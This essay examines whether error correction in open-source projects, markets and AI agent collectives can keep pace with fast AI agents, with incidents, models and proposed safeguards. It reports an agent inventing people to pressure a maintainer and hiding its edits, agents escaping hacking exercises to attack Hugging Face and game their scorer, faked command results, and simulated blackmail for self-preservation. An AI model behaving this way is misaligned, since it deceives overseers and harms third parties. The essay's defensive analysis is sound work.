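AI tools have made the search much more effective. Stenberg says they led to between 200 and 300 repairs in curl over eight to ten months. However, many people now use the same few tools. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Linux creator Linus Torvalds complaining of "enormous duplication" in reports to the Linux security mailing list. A hundred people running the same scanner may find little more than one would, because they probably also miss the same faults.

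If one or even two scanners find nothing, that is weak evidence that the code is sound, because a different scanner can still find faults. In August 2026 Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more in curl. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the security company AISLE found six vulnerabilities within days. AISLE sells its scanner, so it has an interest in the claim, but the number fits curl's own records. Three vulnerabilities were awaiting the next release when Stenberg wrote, and that release fixed nine. He then announced that the release planned for 14 October would fix 22 more, including one of high severity.

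### How do projects treat changes written by agents?

Projects accept most of the changes that AI agents propose, though a smaller share than they accept from people. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares 31,268 closed pull requests by agents with 6,135 by people. Maintainers merged 76.8% of the agents' requests and 82.8% of the people's. Acceptance rates differ more between agents. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), the average rate was 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot, and changes to documentation were accepted more often than changes to what the software does.

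A rejected change isn't necessarily faulty. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that most rejections had to do with the project's circumstances, for instance because another developer had already made the change or the pull request was too big. Reviewers also abandon some pull requests, according to research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026).

Acceptance doesn't show that a change is right, especially if nobody looked at it for long. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) studied changes meant to make software faster and found that the median time to merge was about two minutes for agents' work and more than two and a half hours for people's. A fast merge doesn't necessarily mean little review, because someone may have checked the agent's work before opening the pull request. AIDev, the dataset behind many studies of agents' pull requests, does not separate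 agents that acted alone from agents that a person was directing.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of AI agents' pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's. But the reviewer may be another AI agent. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 248,641 pull requests that one AI agent wrote and at least one AI agent reviewed. In 84% of them, at least one reviewer was the same product as the author. One product can offer several models and two products can share one, so this figure doesn't measure how often the author and reviewer used the same model. Still, many of these reviews probably suffer from correlated errors and from models' preference for their own work.

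It's harder to find out what happens to code after it's merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an analysis in which developers modified agents' code less often than people's, but a larger share of the changes to agents' code were corrections. That could mean agents' code needs less attention, or that developers give it less than it needs. There are few comparable figures for how often projects reverse agents' changes, so we can't tell from acceptance rates how many changes were wrongly accepted.

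Maintainers also can't easily tell which pull requests will take up most of their time. Using only what is known at submission, *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) predicted acceptance well, partly from how clear the description was, but predicted review effort poorly. Perhaps careful contributors write both clearer descriptions and better code. But an agent can write a clear description of bad code too, so clear descriptions may become a less useful clue for maintainers.

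### Disclosure and human responsibility

Unlike Wikipedia, most open-source projects with a policy on AI allow it. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of popular projects, 83.3% of policies permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbade it. Tests may be part of the reason, because they let a project partly check a change without reading it. About two thirds of the policies required a high level of human involvement, 48.8% required contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 43.4% held the human contributor accountable for the result.

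Open-source projects' rules on disclosing AI use are often vague. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) quotes projects that ask for disclosure if AI wrote a "significant" portion of the code or the contributor used it "meaningfully". Honest people could easily disagree about what either word covers.

Disclosure rules are also hard to enforce. Stenberg asked people who reported vulnerabilities in curl whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a Linux news site, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders didn't work well either, because they could open a new account the next day. A disclosure rule probably helps a maintainer decide how carefully to read an honest contributor's work, but it does very little to stop someone who wants to get bad code accepted.

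### More faults than anyone can repair

In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports because so many were worthless and AI-written. Within a few months the reports were better than ever, but they were arriving more than once a day, four to five times as often as in 2024. OpenSSL went from about nine security messages a month to about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

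Good reports can take up more time than bad ones. A maintainer can close a report once she sees that it's nonsense, but if it's right, she has to assess the danger, write a repair (a *patch*), find out when the fault first appeared and write a public warning. Even a good AI report needs checking. Mythos's first scan of curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and curl's security team spent several hours reducing them to one. Of the other four, three described limitations already in the documentation and one was an ordinary bug.

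Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so readers can see the trend.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
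| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported vulnerabilities that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog of unpatched ones nearly tripled. Between the two dates, projects patched about three vulnerabilities a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that patching rate, projects would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

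These figures probably overstate the amount of necessary work. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that includes duplicates and faults that maintainers may never consider worth fixing. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without this review. Patches also take time, and Anthropic may not know about all of them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that so few of the vulnerabilities had patches and criticised the company for withholding details. Still, the curl and OpenSSL projects, which receive such reports, describe the same pressure, and Anthropic itself says the bottleneck is people's capacity to assess, report and patch faults. Even if the fix is obvious to someone, as Raymond expected, that person also needs time to make it.

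One remedy is to filter the findings before they reach maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft filtered thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects. Torvalds also wants people who report a fault to send a patch with it. The maintainer then doesn't have to write the patch but still has to review it, and a bad patch can introduce a new fault.

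Curl's maintainers tried something more drastic and accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg says they felt immediate relief and caught up on other work. They feared a surge of reports in August, but only seven came in the first week, one of which described a real vulnerability. However, any fault that someone would have reported in July stayed in the code longer, and Stenberg acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited.

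### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent used some of the same tactics as the xz attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was giving agents a difficult hacking exercise, with internet access and some of the usual safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

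Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks it did so to complete the task, but isn't certain whether the agent knew that the people were real. The conditions were unusual, and AISI found actions outside the permitted scope in only 10 of 122 runs, so we can't infer from the incident how often agents would behave like this in ordinary use.

The attack failed because the agent couldn't merge the code itself and the person who could was suspicious. AISI's security team also noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within an hour, but its monitoring had not been designed to catch such behaviour as it happened. AISI describes the margin in several cases as "narrow" because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. In *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, Mitchell (2026) reports similar warnings from security specialists about approval that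 rests on one person's judgement.

Unlike the agent's invented people, Jia Tan had a long record of useful work, and Collin gave him the power to merge changes. An agent could build such a record by making good contributions for a year or two, and in many projects at once. Suppose each maintainer has a 95% chance of refusing a malicious change, and an attacker tries 50 projects. If the maintainers' decisions are independent, the chance that all 50 refuse is about 8%.

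Requiring a second maintainer's approval would help, unless both maintainers trust the same bad contributor. But many projects have only one maintainer, and an attacker who becomes a maintainer, as Jia Tan did, could give one of the approvals.

Refusing pull requests takes much less work than approving them, which helps as their number grows. A maintainer has to understand a change to merge it safely, but not to reject it. She'll reject some good work, but an overloaded project can stay fairly safe from bad contributors as long as its maintainers resist the pressure to approve changes. Refusal doesn't help with faults already in the code, which stay there until someone has time to repair them.

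## Can correction keep pace with agents that act in seconds?

*Correction delay* is the time from an error's appearance to its removal. It varies enormously, even among errors that someone eventually finds.

| Error | Correction delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vandalism on English Wikipedia | 4 minutes | Cobb's median for 2009 |
| The xz backdoor | About a month | One case, from first release to Debian's return to an older version |
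| A mistake in accounts with an annual audit | 6 months before the audit starts | Average if mistakes occur evenly over the year |
| Heartbleed | About 2 years | One case |
| A false result in a retracted paper | About 33 months | Average from Steen, Casadevall and Fang |

Courts can take longer still, and an innocent prisoner may wait decades for an exoneration.

AI agents work much faster than this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) studied a message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July 2026 and used to attack Hugging Face. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, or about one every nine seconds. At that rate, agents would post about 26 messages in Wikipedia's four minutes, and more than nine million in the 33 months before a retraction.

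Most messages aren't errors, and a slow check may be enough for an error that doesn't spread. The danger is an error that other agents copy before anyone removes it.

### When does an error spread faster than its correction?

A simple model illustrates the problem. Suppose agents copy each wrong item, such as a false price in a shared file, at rate $a$, and checkers remove each copy at rate $b$. An item then lasts $1/b$ on average, so agents make $a/b$ copies of it, each of which leads to another $a/b$ copies, and so on. If $a/b$ is below 1, the error dies out, and the average number of wrong items is

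$$1 + \frac{a}{b} + \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - a/b}$$

If $a/b$ is above 1, the error can grow without limit, although checkers may get lucky and remove the first few copies in time.

Suppose agents copy each wrong item 6 times an hour. If checkers remove an item after 5 minutes on average, agents make an average of 0.5 copies of it first, and one original leads to an average total of 2 wrong items, including itself. If removal takes 9 minutes, agents make 0.9 copies of each item and the average total is 10. At 10 minutes, they make one copy of each item and the average total has no limit. If removal takes a day, agents copy each item 144 times before checkers remove it.

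A small slowdown in correction can therefore do a lot of harm when errors spread. ClueBot NG's outages did limited harm because vandalism doesn't copy itself. If an error does spread, taking 10 minutes to correct it instead of 5 can mean an outbreak rather than two wrong items.

An operator might instead remove every copy in a single recall. If nobody removes any copies before the recall, the average number after $T$ hours is $e^{aT}$. If each copy is copied an average of 6 times an hour ($a = 6$), there are about 400 copies after one hour and about 163,000 after two.

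The model leaves out a lot. Real agents would ignore most errors and copy a few hundreds of times. The number of agents is limited, so growth has to stop eventually. Checkers may slow down when errors pile up, as open-source maintainers have under the surge of vulnerability reports. Agents that share a base model may also make the same mistake without copying it from each other. Removing a false price also doesn't cancel the orders that agents have already placed because of it.

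### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without open access to the internet. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 exercises have not been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared internal service.

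Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They seem to have mostly been trying to learn how the program that scored their work operated so that they could fool it.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
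|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other notes and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed an agent doing this |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal network | Responders followed up an alert, found a message board and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the internal service | Responders found that agents had administrator access, and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted the exercises |
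| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new board | |
| 10 July | Found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and shared them | |
| 11 July | Took data from Hugging Face's servers, then ran their own code there | |
| 13 July | Lost their access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| 19 July | Got further into OpenAI's own systems | Responders investigated a new alert |
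| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and stopped the exercises |

OpenAI took nine days from the first theft of data to recognise that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tom's Hardware summarises in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

People at OpenAI had noticed warning signs weeks earlier. The first two of the five steps in correcting an error had worked by 27 June, when a tool raised the alarm and responders traced it to the exercises. The third failed because they decided the run could continue. After the outage in July, responders repaired the service, but the leaders in charge of such incidents didn't realise how significant the messages were. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

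The agents sent messages every few seconds, but the attack developed much more slowly. More than two days passed between the start of the new board and the first theft of data from Hugging Face, so a person could have stopped the exercises in time to protect Hugging Face if the rules had required it. There was less time to prevent the break-in at a smaller outside system, which the agents had entered by the morning of 9 July.

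OpenAI has since changed those rules. Its monitors should now notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June run continued because nobody thought it had to stop, but staff should now pause a similar run by default if the monitors rate the alert as severe enough.

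That would still leave up to an hour for the agents to act. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the attack at 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI is judging its own system in hindsight, and the alert in June also reached responders.

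Luck may also have helped limit the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Activity had already fallen a lot by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

### A five-second pause

Financial markets faced a similar problem earlier, because trading programs can react to each other faster than people can follow. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and began to recover within minutes.

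FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes how the crash unfolded. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Minis, contracts whose value follows an index of large American companies. Over the same period, long-term sellers, including the fund manager, sold about 80,000 contracts in total, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000.

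At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The pause was meant to prevent a chain reaction. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price falls below a certain level, and those sales can push the price down far enough to trigger more such sales.

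After the pause, selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to rise. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so the pause evidently worked without stopping the seller that had helped cause the fall. We can't tell from one event whether prices would have kept falling without the pause, but it came exactly at the day's low, and a presentation by the SEC (2010), which regulates American share trading, also dates the rebound from the pause.

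Understanding the crash took far longer. Regulators published a preliminary report after twelve days (Gensler and Schapiro, 2010, *Statement by CFTC Chairman Gensler and SEC Chairman Schapiro*) and the final one after nearly five months (CFTC and SEC, 2010, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*). The exchange's software could stop trading in time because the halt didn't depend on finding out why prices were falling. The Decoder reports that METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, expects a full investigation of an incident like the one at Hugging Face to take weeks or months. An AI collective therefore also needs a way to stop before anyone has worked out what went wrong.

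Pauses can cause trouble if they cover only part of a system. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares during the crash, but other exchanges didn't. Regulators' early hypothesis was that this made matters worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. OpenAI's agents could also go elsewhere. Rebuilding the internal service on 6 July erased their messages, but they had a new board two days later.

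Deciding what should trigger a pause is also harder with AI agents, because there is no market price to watch. One possible signal is a sudden change in what many agents are doing. On 11 July the share of agents on the board that were taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. But a harmless collective might look the same when its operator gives every agent a new task. If four false alarms a day each stop 1,000 agents for 30 minutes, the operator loses 2,000 of 24,000 possible agent-hours, or about 8%.

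### Slowing agents down and undoing their work

In the copying model, halving the copying rate helps as much as doubling the removal rate. If checkers take 15 minutes to remove an error and each copy produces 6 more an hour, the ratio of copying to removal is 1.5, and the error can spread without limit. Capping copying at 2 an hour lowers the ratio to 0.5, and the error dies out.

Wikipedia limits how often its bots can edit, but a limit on each agent does little to restrain a large collective. A thousand agents that each wait ten seconds between actions can together still take 100 actions a second, so the operator needs a limit on the total as well. Rate limits also slow down good work, including corrections. Wikipedia partly avoids this by letting bots that remove vandalism edit twice as often as other bots.

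Automatic checks delay good work less, as long as they don't raise too many false alarms. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI with much of the work of detecting the attack. OpenAI offers customers a second model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen. OpenAI didn't use this reviewer in the hacking exercises, but later tested it on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results are preliminary, and to judge the reviewer we would also need to know how many harmless actions it flags.

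If an operator can easily undo an action, it can let agents act first and check the action afterwards. The agents' attack included both reversible and irreversible actions. They proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but the proposal was closed and the code deleted before it could reach any product. They also downloaded four private repositories. Hugging Face can't reverse that the way it can replace a stolen password, because it can't take back what someone has read.

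A recall requires *provenance records*, which show who produced each item and what other work relied on it. If an agent enters a false price, the operator can use these records to find every quotation and order based on that price. Scientists often keep citing papers after a retraction, but software could automatically suspend any work that relied on a withdrawn item until someone had checked it. However, agents have to record everything they use, and the records won't show where an error spread if an agent put it into its own words without naming the source.

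The events of July show that a recall can easily miss something. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI also had to withdraw the research model itself. By 23 July, staff had reported that every use of that model family was shut down, but six days later they found another version still running.

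Deleting the agents' messages didn't change the model either. OpenAI found that during training, agents had sometimes earned rewards after getting around restrictions or using improvised channels to communicate, which reinforced the behaviour. So the agents didn't need the old messages to start the new board in July.

Agents also must not be able to alter provenance records. Agents had faked the results of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though apparently only in small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors read. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, but anyone who relies on such records would want to know whether they are.

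### Waiting only when it matters

Review slows agents least when it delays only the actions nobody can undo. Suppose a collective takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 50 are irreversible, such as payments to new suppliers or emails to customers. If a person needs five minutes to review an action, checking everything would take more than 800 hours a day. Checking only the irreversible actions would take about four hours, and the agents could do everything else at full speed.

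It is hard to tell which actions are irreversible. When an agent posted Hugging Face users' credentials on the board, the post might have looked like any other message, but other agents could then use the credentials. Several small actions can also add up to something that nobody can undo, as when an agent splits a large payment into many small ones that don't need approval.

A delay is also useless if nobody looks at the proposal in the meantime. In July one agent announced a risky plan and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. Nobody did, so it went ahead. Another agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent and dropped the idea when another agent refused. The second approach is safer because the agent waited for an answer instead of treating silence as permission.

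### Do fast checkers miss what the agents miss?

People can't read messages as fast as agents write them, so other AI agents will probably do much of the checking. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long. They relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using an estimated $400,000 worth of computing credits, and say they couldn't have done a similar investigation in that time without AI.

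The analysis agents often took the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that reviewed this didn't make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

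GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, so these may be correlated errors. But most of the agents under review ran on the other model, and nobody compared Sol with a different checker on the same transcripts. Anyone who reads a long account from one side may also start to sympathise with it. Still, Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

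The attackers quickly corrected some of each other's errors. When one agent tried a risky experiment and stopped responding, others concluded within about ten minutes that it had failed for good and told everyone not to repeat the experiment. But they never corrected a mistake that helped motivate the attack. After reading the published paper about ExploitGym, agents on the board believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed with answers they had already worked out by cheating. More messages between agents didn't help, because the people who knew there was no check weren't on the board.

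The copying model shows why a shared blind spot matters so much when errors spread. Suppose a fast checker looks at each item every 5 minutes on average and has a 90% chance of recognising an error. If its misses are random, it will probably catch the error on the next pass. With 6 copies an hour, the average total is 2.25 wrong items, compared with 2 if the checker never missed. But if the checker can't recognise one kind of error, looking again doesn't help, and that kind will keep spreading until someone else finds it, even if the checker removes every other error within minutes.

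Operators can reduce this risk by using a different base model for some checks and simple rules for others, such as an alarm whenever an agent that should be offline reaches the internet. People can also read a random sample of what the fast checkers approve. If 5% of approved items contain an error that the checkers can't detect, someone who carefully reads 50 items a day has about a 92% chance of coming across at least one of them each day. Once that person describes the error, engineers may be able to write a software test that looks for the remaining copies.

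## Which safeguards depend on the members being human?

A pause or a speed limit restrains people and AI agents alike. Many other safeguards only give members a reason to behave well, and that reason may not apply to an agent. An accountant who signs false accounts can lose her licence and will probably feel ashamed, but an agent in the same job may have no licence to lose and may not feel shame.

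AI collectives may have much the same problems as human organisations. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper, sorts the failures catalogued from 1,642 recorded runs of AI systems almost perfectly into problems that organisation researchers had already identified in groups of people. But a problem may still need a new solution if the old one relied on the members having careers.

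### Identity and reputation

People keep one identity for life, so others can remember what they did. Their reputations help others decide whom to trust and give them something to lose. Restarting an agent under a new name undermines both functions. Also, if an operator makes 1,000 copies of an agent with an excellent record and then changes the copies' base model, all 1,000 benefit from a record that a different model earned.

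Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, including a reputation score:

$$r = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ start at 1. Good outcomes, such as an accepted contribution, add to $\alpha$, and bad ones add to $\beta$. If each outcome adds 1, an agent with 3 successes and 12 failures has a score of 4/17, or 0.24, while a new account has 0.5. An agent with more failures than successes could therefore raise its score by opening a new account. To prevent this, Johnson gives newcomers the lowest voting weight and doesn't let them review until they have a longer record. This also holds back good newcomers, which Wikipedia's experience suggests can be harmful.

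In Johnson's simulation of 100 agents, weighting votes by reputation raised precision (the share of accepted items that deserved acceptance) by 3.2 percentage points in moderately difficult conditions and 6.9 in harder ones. However, an agent also gains reputation when its vote matches the group's final decision. If most agents share a base model and make the same mistake, the one that spots it loses reputation.

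Making the operator legally liable gives it a lasting reason to care how its agents behave. Srinivasan (2026) points out that this requires identity standards that connect each agent to its developer, since even a perfect log of an agent's actions is little use if nobody knows who is responsible for the agent. Courts also need a rule for harm that several developers' agents cause together. Suppose one company's agent plans a delivery, a second company's agent books the truck, and the cargo spoils. The law could let the victim claim the full amount from either company, divide it by fault, or presume that the planning agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

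Liability is slow, and it doesn't deter an operator with no money. A *deposit*, which the operator pays in advance and loses if its agent breaks a rule, helps with both problems. It also puts a price on new accounts. If each account requires a deposit of 200 euros, an operator needs 200,000 euros to open 1,000.

A useful register of AI agents would record each agent's operator, who can pay for damage, and its model version and instructions, which help predict what it will do. When the operator changes the model, the agent's performance record should start again, but the operator's record should continue.

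### Effort, conscience and outside loyalties

The effort of writing a paper discourages careless work without anyone enforcing a rule, but this safeguard largely disappears when an agent can write one for $15. A submission fee, like MoltJournal's review credits, can restore some of the deterrent. Suppose acceptance is worth 1,000 euros to an operator, and reviewers accept 5% of careless papers and 40% of careful ones. Ignoring the small cost of writing, a careless paper is worth submitting only if the fee is below 50 euros, and a careful one only if it is below 400. Any fee between the two discourages only careless papers. But if reviewers can't tell careless papers from careful ones, no fee will discourage only the careless ones. A fee that is trivial for a large company may also exclude a student. A limit on submissions is fairer to the student, provided it applies to each operator rather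 than each agent.

Conscience and professional norms matter most where nobody is checking. They can keep a cashier from stealing from an unwatched till. Developers try to train similar dispositions into models, and often succeed, but these dispositions can fail under pressure. Pierucci and colleagues cite simulations in which leading models used blackmail and deception while acknowledging that they were breaking the rules, so an operator can't assume that an agent will follow a rule just because it knows the rule.

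People also have loyalties outside the institution. These can corrupt a check, as when a reviewer approves a friend's paper, but they can also protect it. An engineer whose employer tells her to hide a safety fault may go to the regulator out of loyalty to her profession, her neighbours or her children. An agent's only comparable loyalties may be those its developer trained into it. Those could be enough to make it refuse an operator's order to commit fraud, but every copy of the model would share the same blind spots. An operator can also instruct an agent to report problems to someone outside, but can later delete that instruction.

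### Punishing an act or preventing it

A *sanction* is a penalty imposed on a member for breaking a rule, such as a fine for speeding. A device that stops a car from going faster than 120 km/h makes the act impossible instead of punishing it. Researchers who study rules for software agents call this *regimentation*.

Sanctions rely on the offender's ability to learn from a penalty or fear the next one. According to Johnson, many agents keep no memory between sessions, so an agent may not know it has ever been punished. He concludes that sanctions for such agents should be restrictions that the software enforces, such as taking away the right to vote. These restrictions work mostly by preventing further offenses.

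An agent that does remember might respond to a threat in the wrong way. If it is pursuing a goal, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, since that would stop it from reaching the goal. It could do so by obeying the rules or by hiding its violations. Some of the simulated blackmail that Pierucci and colleagues cite served to keep the model running.

Prevention doesn't require an agent to remember, fear or care about anything. But someone has to describe the forbidden act in advance, in terms software can check. For example, a bank's software can block any payment above 1,000 euros, but it can't block every misleading email because it can't reliably tell which emails are misleading.

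### Did the fines work, or the advice?

Pierucci and colleagues tested their penalty scheme in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by an AI agent, repeatedly decided how much to make of each of two products. The more they made of a product, the lower its price. The firms could collude without communicating, by each specialising in a different product.

The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. The researchers ran each of three conditions 90 times. The agents had no rules in the first condition, and their prompts banned collusion in the second. In the third, a program monitored them for signs of collusion and applied public penalties that rose from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally to suspension. The researchers graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

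| | No rules | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). Penalties reduced the average grade for all six pairs.

It is less clear that the penalties worked by reducing profits. The program deducted fines from profits, and each agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise its firm's long-run profit, so the agents had a reason to avoid fines. But in every round they also received a notice with their current status and advice on how to recover, including to "diversify across commodities". An agent could follow this advice without considering the fine. The written ban also prohibited specialising, but it never changed and gave agents no feedback on how they were doing. None of the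 three conditions had notices without fines, so the study can't separate their effects. Researchers could do so by adding one condition with notices but no fines, and another with fines but no advice.

The number of penalties suggests that the threat alone was not enough. The program issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. One GPT-5 Mini firm was fined $1,442 in round 11, and its notice in round 25 still showed zero clean rounds.

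The program also penalised firms for specialising and for dominating a product's market, the same two behaviours the study used to measure collusion. Firms might have learned to satisfy the measure without competing much harder. Profits were 16% lower than in the market without rules, which would fit real competition, but the fines may explain some of the drop.

### Do agents choose to be punished?

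In the market, a program imposed the penalties. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied whether agents would choose to join a group with penalties and pay to punish each other. They used a *public-goods game*, in which everyone benefits from a shared fund but each player does better by letting others pay for it.

Seven agents with the same base model played 15 rounds. In each round they received 20 tokens, chose one of two groups, and decided how much to put into their group's fund. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. With all seven in one group, a contributor got back about 0.23 tokens for each token contributed. One group allowed sanctions, so its members could spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

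The table includes results from an earlier experiment with people, on which the researchers based theirs.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
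| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed about as much as people did and almost always joined the group with sanctions, but it hardly ever punished anyone. People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. The most cooperative models therefore achieved a similar result to people in a different way, and penalties rarely had a chance to influence behavior by reducing payoffs. The o3-mini agents always joined the group with sanctions but contributed only about half of their tokens, so joining wasn't enough to ensure high contributions.

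The models trained to reason at length cooperated less. o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, and one of its explanations was that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. The prompts contained no instruction to maximise anything, so whether the agents cooperated depended largely on their existing tendencies. An institution that works with one model may therefore fail when the operator replaces that model with a more capable one.

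The game also changed the agents' labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation. This makes Llama's cooperation more impressive, but may have made punishment less attractive, because an agent couldn't tell whether the one it had punished behaved better afterwards. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their successors may play differently. The agents also chose their own groups, so the results don't show whether the possibility of sanctions made anyone cooperate. Assigning agents to groups at random would test that.

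### Does good behaviour come from the agents or the system?

In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) tested prevention instead of punishment in a simulated mining settlement, where five agents had duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. Software checked every attempted action against the true state of the simulated world, recorded valid actions in a permanent ledger, and rejected invalid ones with an explanation.

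The researchers then disabled parts of the agents' memory, shut agents down mid-task, replaced them with a language model (DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash) and lied to them. Throughout, the ledger remained a single consistent history, and it never accepted the same work twice or a false claim that a duty was complete. Agents that restarted after a shutdown recovered their duties from the record, and in one set of runs the first accepted action came 20 simulated minutes after the shutdown. A good record can therefore replace some of what a lasting identity does, because it can preserve a duty after the agent that had it is gone.

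In the experiment with lies, agents heard about a load of ore that didn't exist. Those set to trust the source made roughly 900 useless attempts per run to act on the claim, while those set to distrust it made none. The software refused all 5,455 attempts that reached it, which protected the record but didn't keep the agents from wasting time.

The original agents also didn't learn from refusals, because nothing in their design used refusals to make decisions. When another agent had reserved something they needed, they tried to take it about 41 times per run, compared with one to three times for the language model. If an agent ignores refusals, someone still has to repair it, even when its errors are prevented.

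The surrounding system can also cause mistakes. In a separate experiment, saboteurs weakened the mine's supports and a tribunal decided who or what was to blame. Under the original rules, the record omitted the last reading before an alarm, so the tribunal couldn't tell a sudden danger from an old one. Adding that reading reduced false accusations from 44 to 4 in 107 cases and raised correct verdicts from 35 to 75, with no change to the agents.

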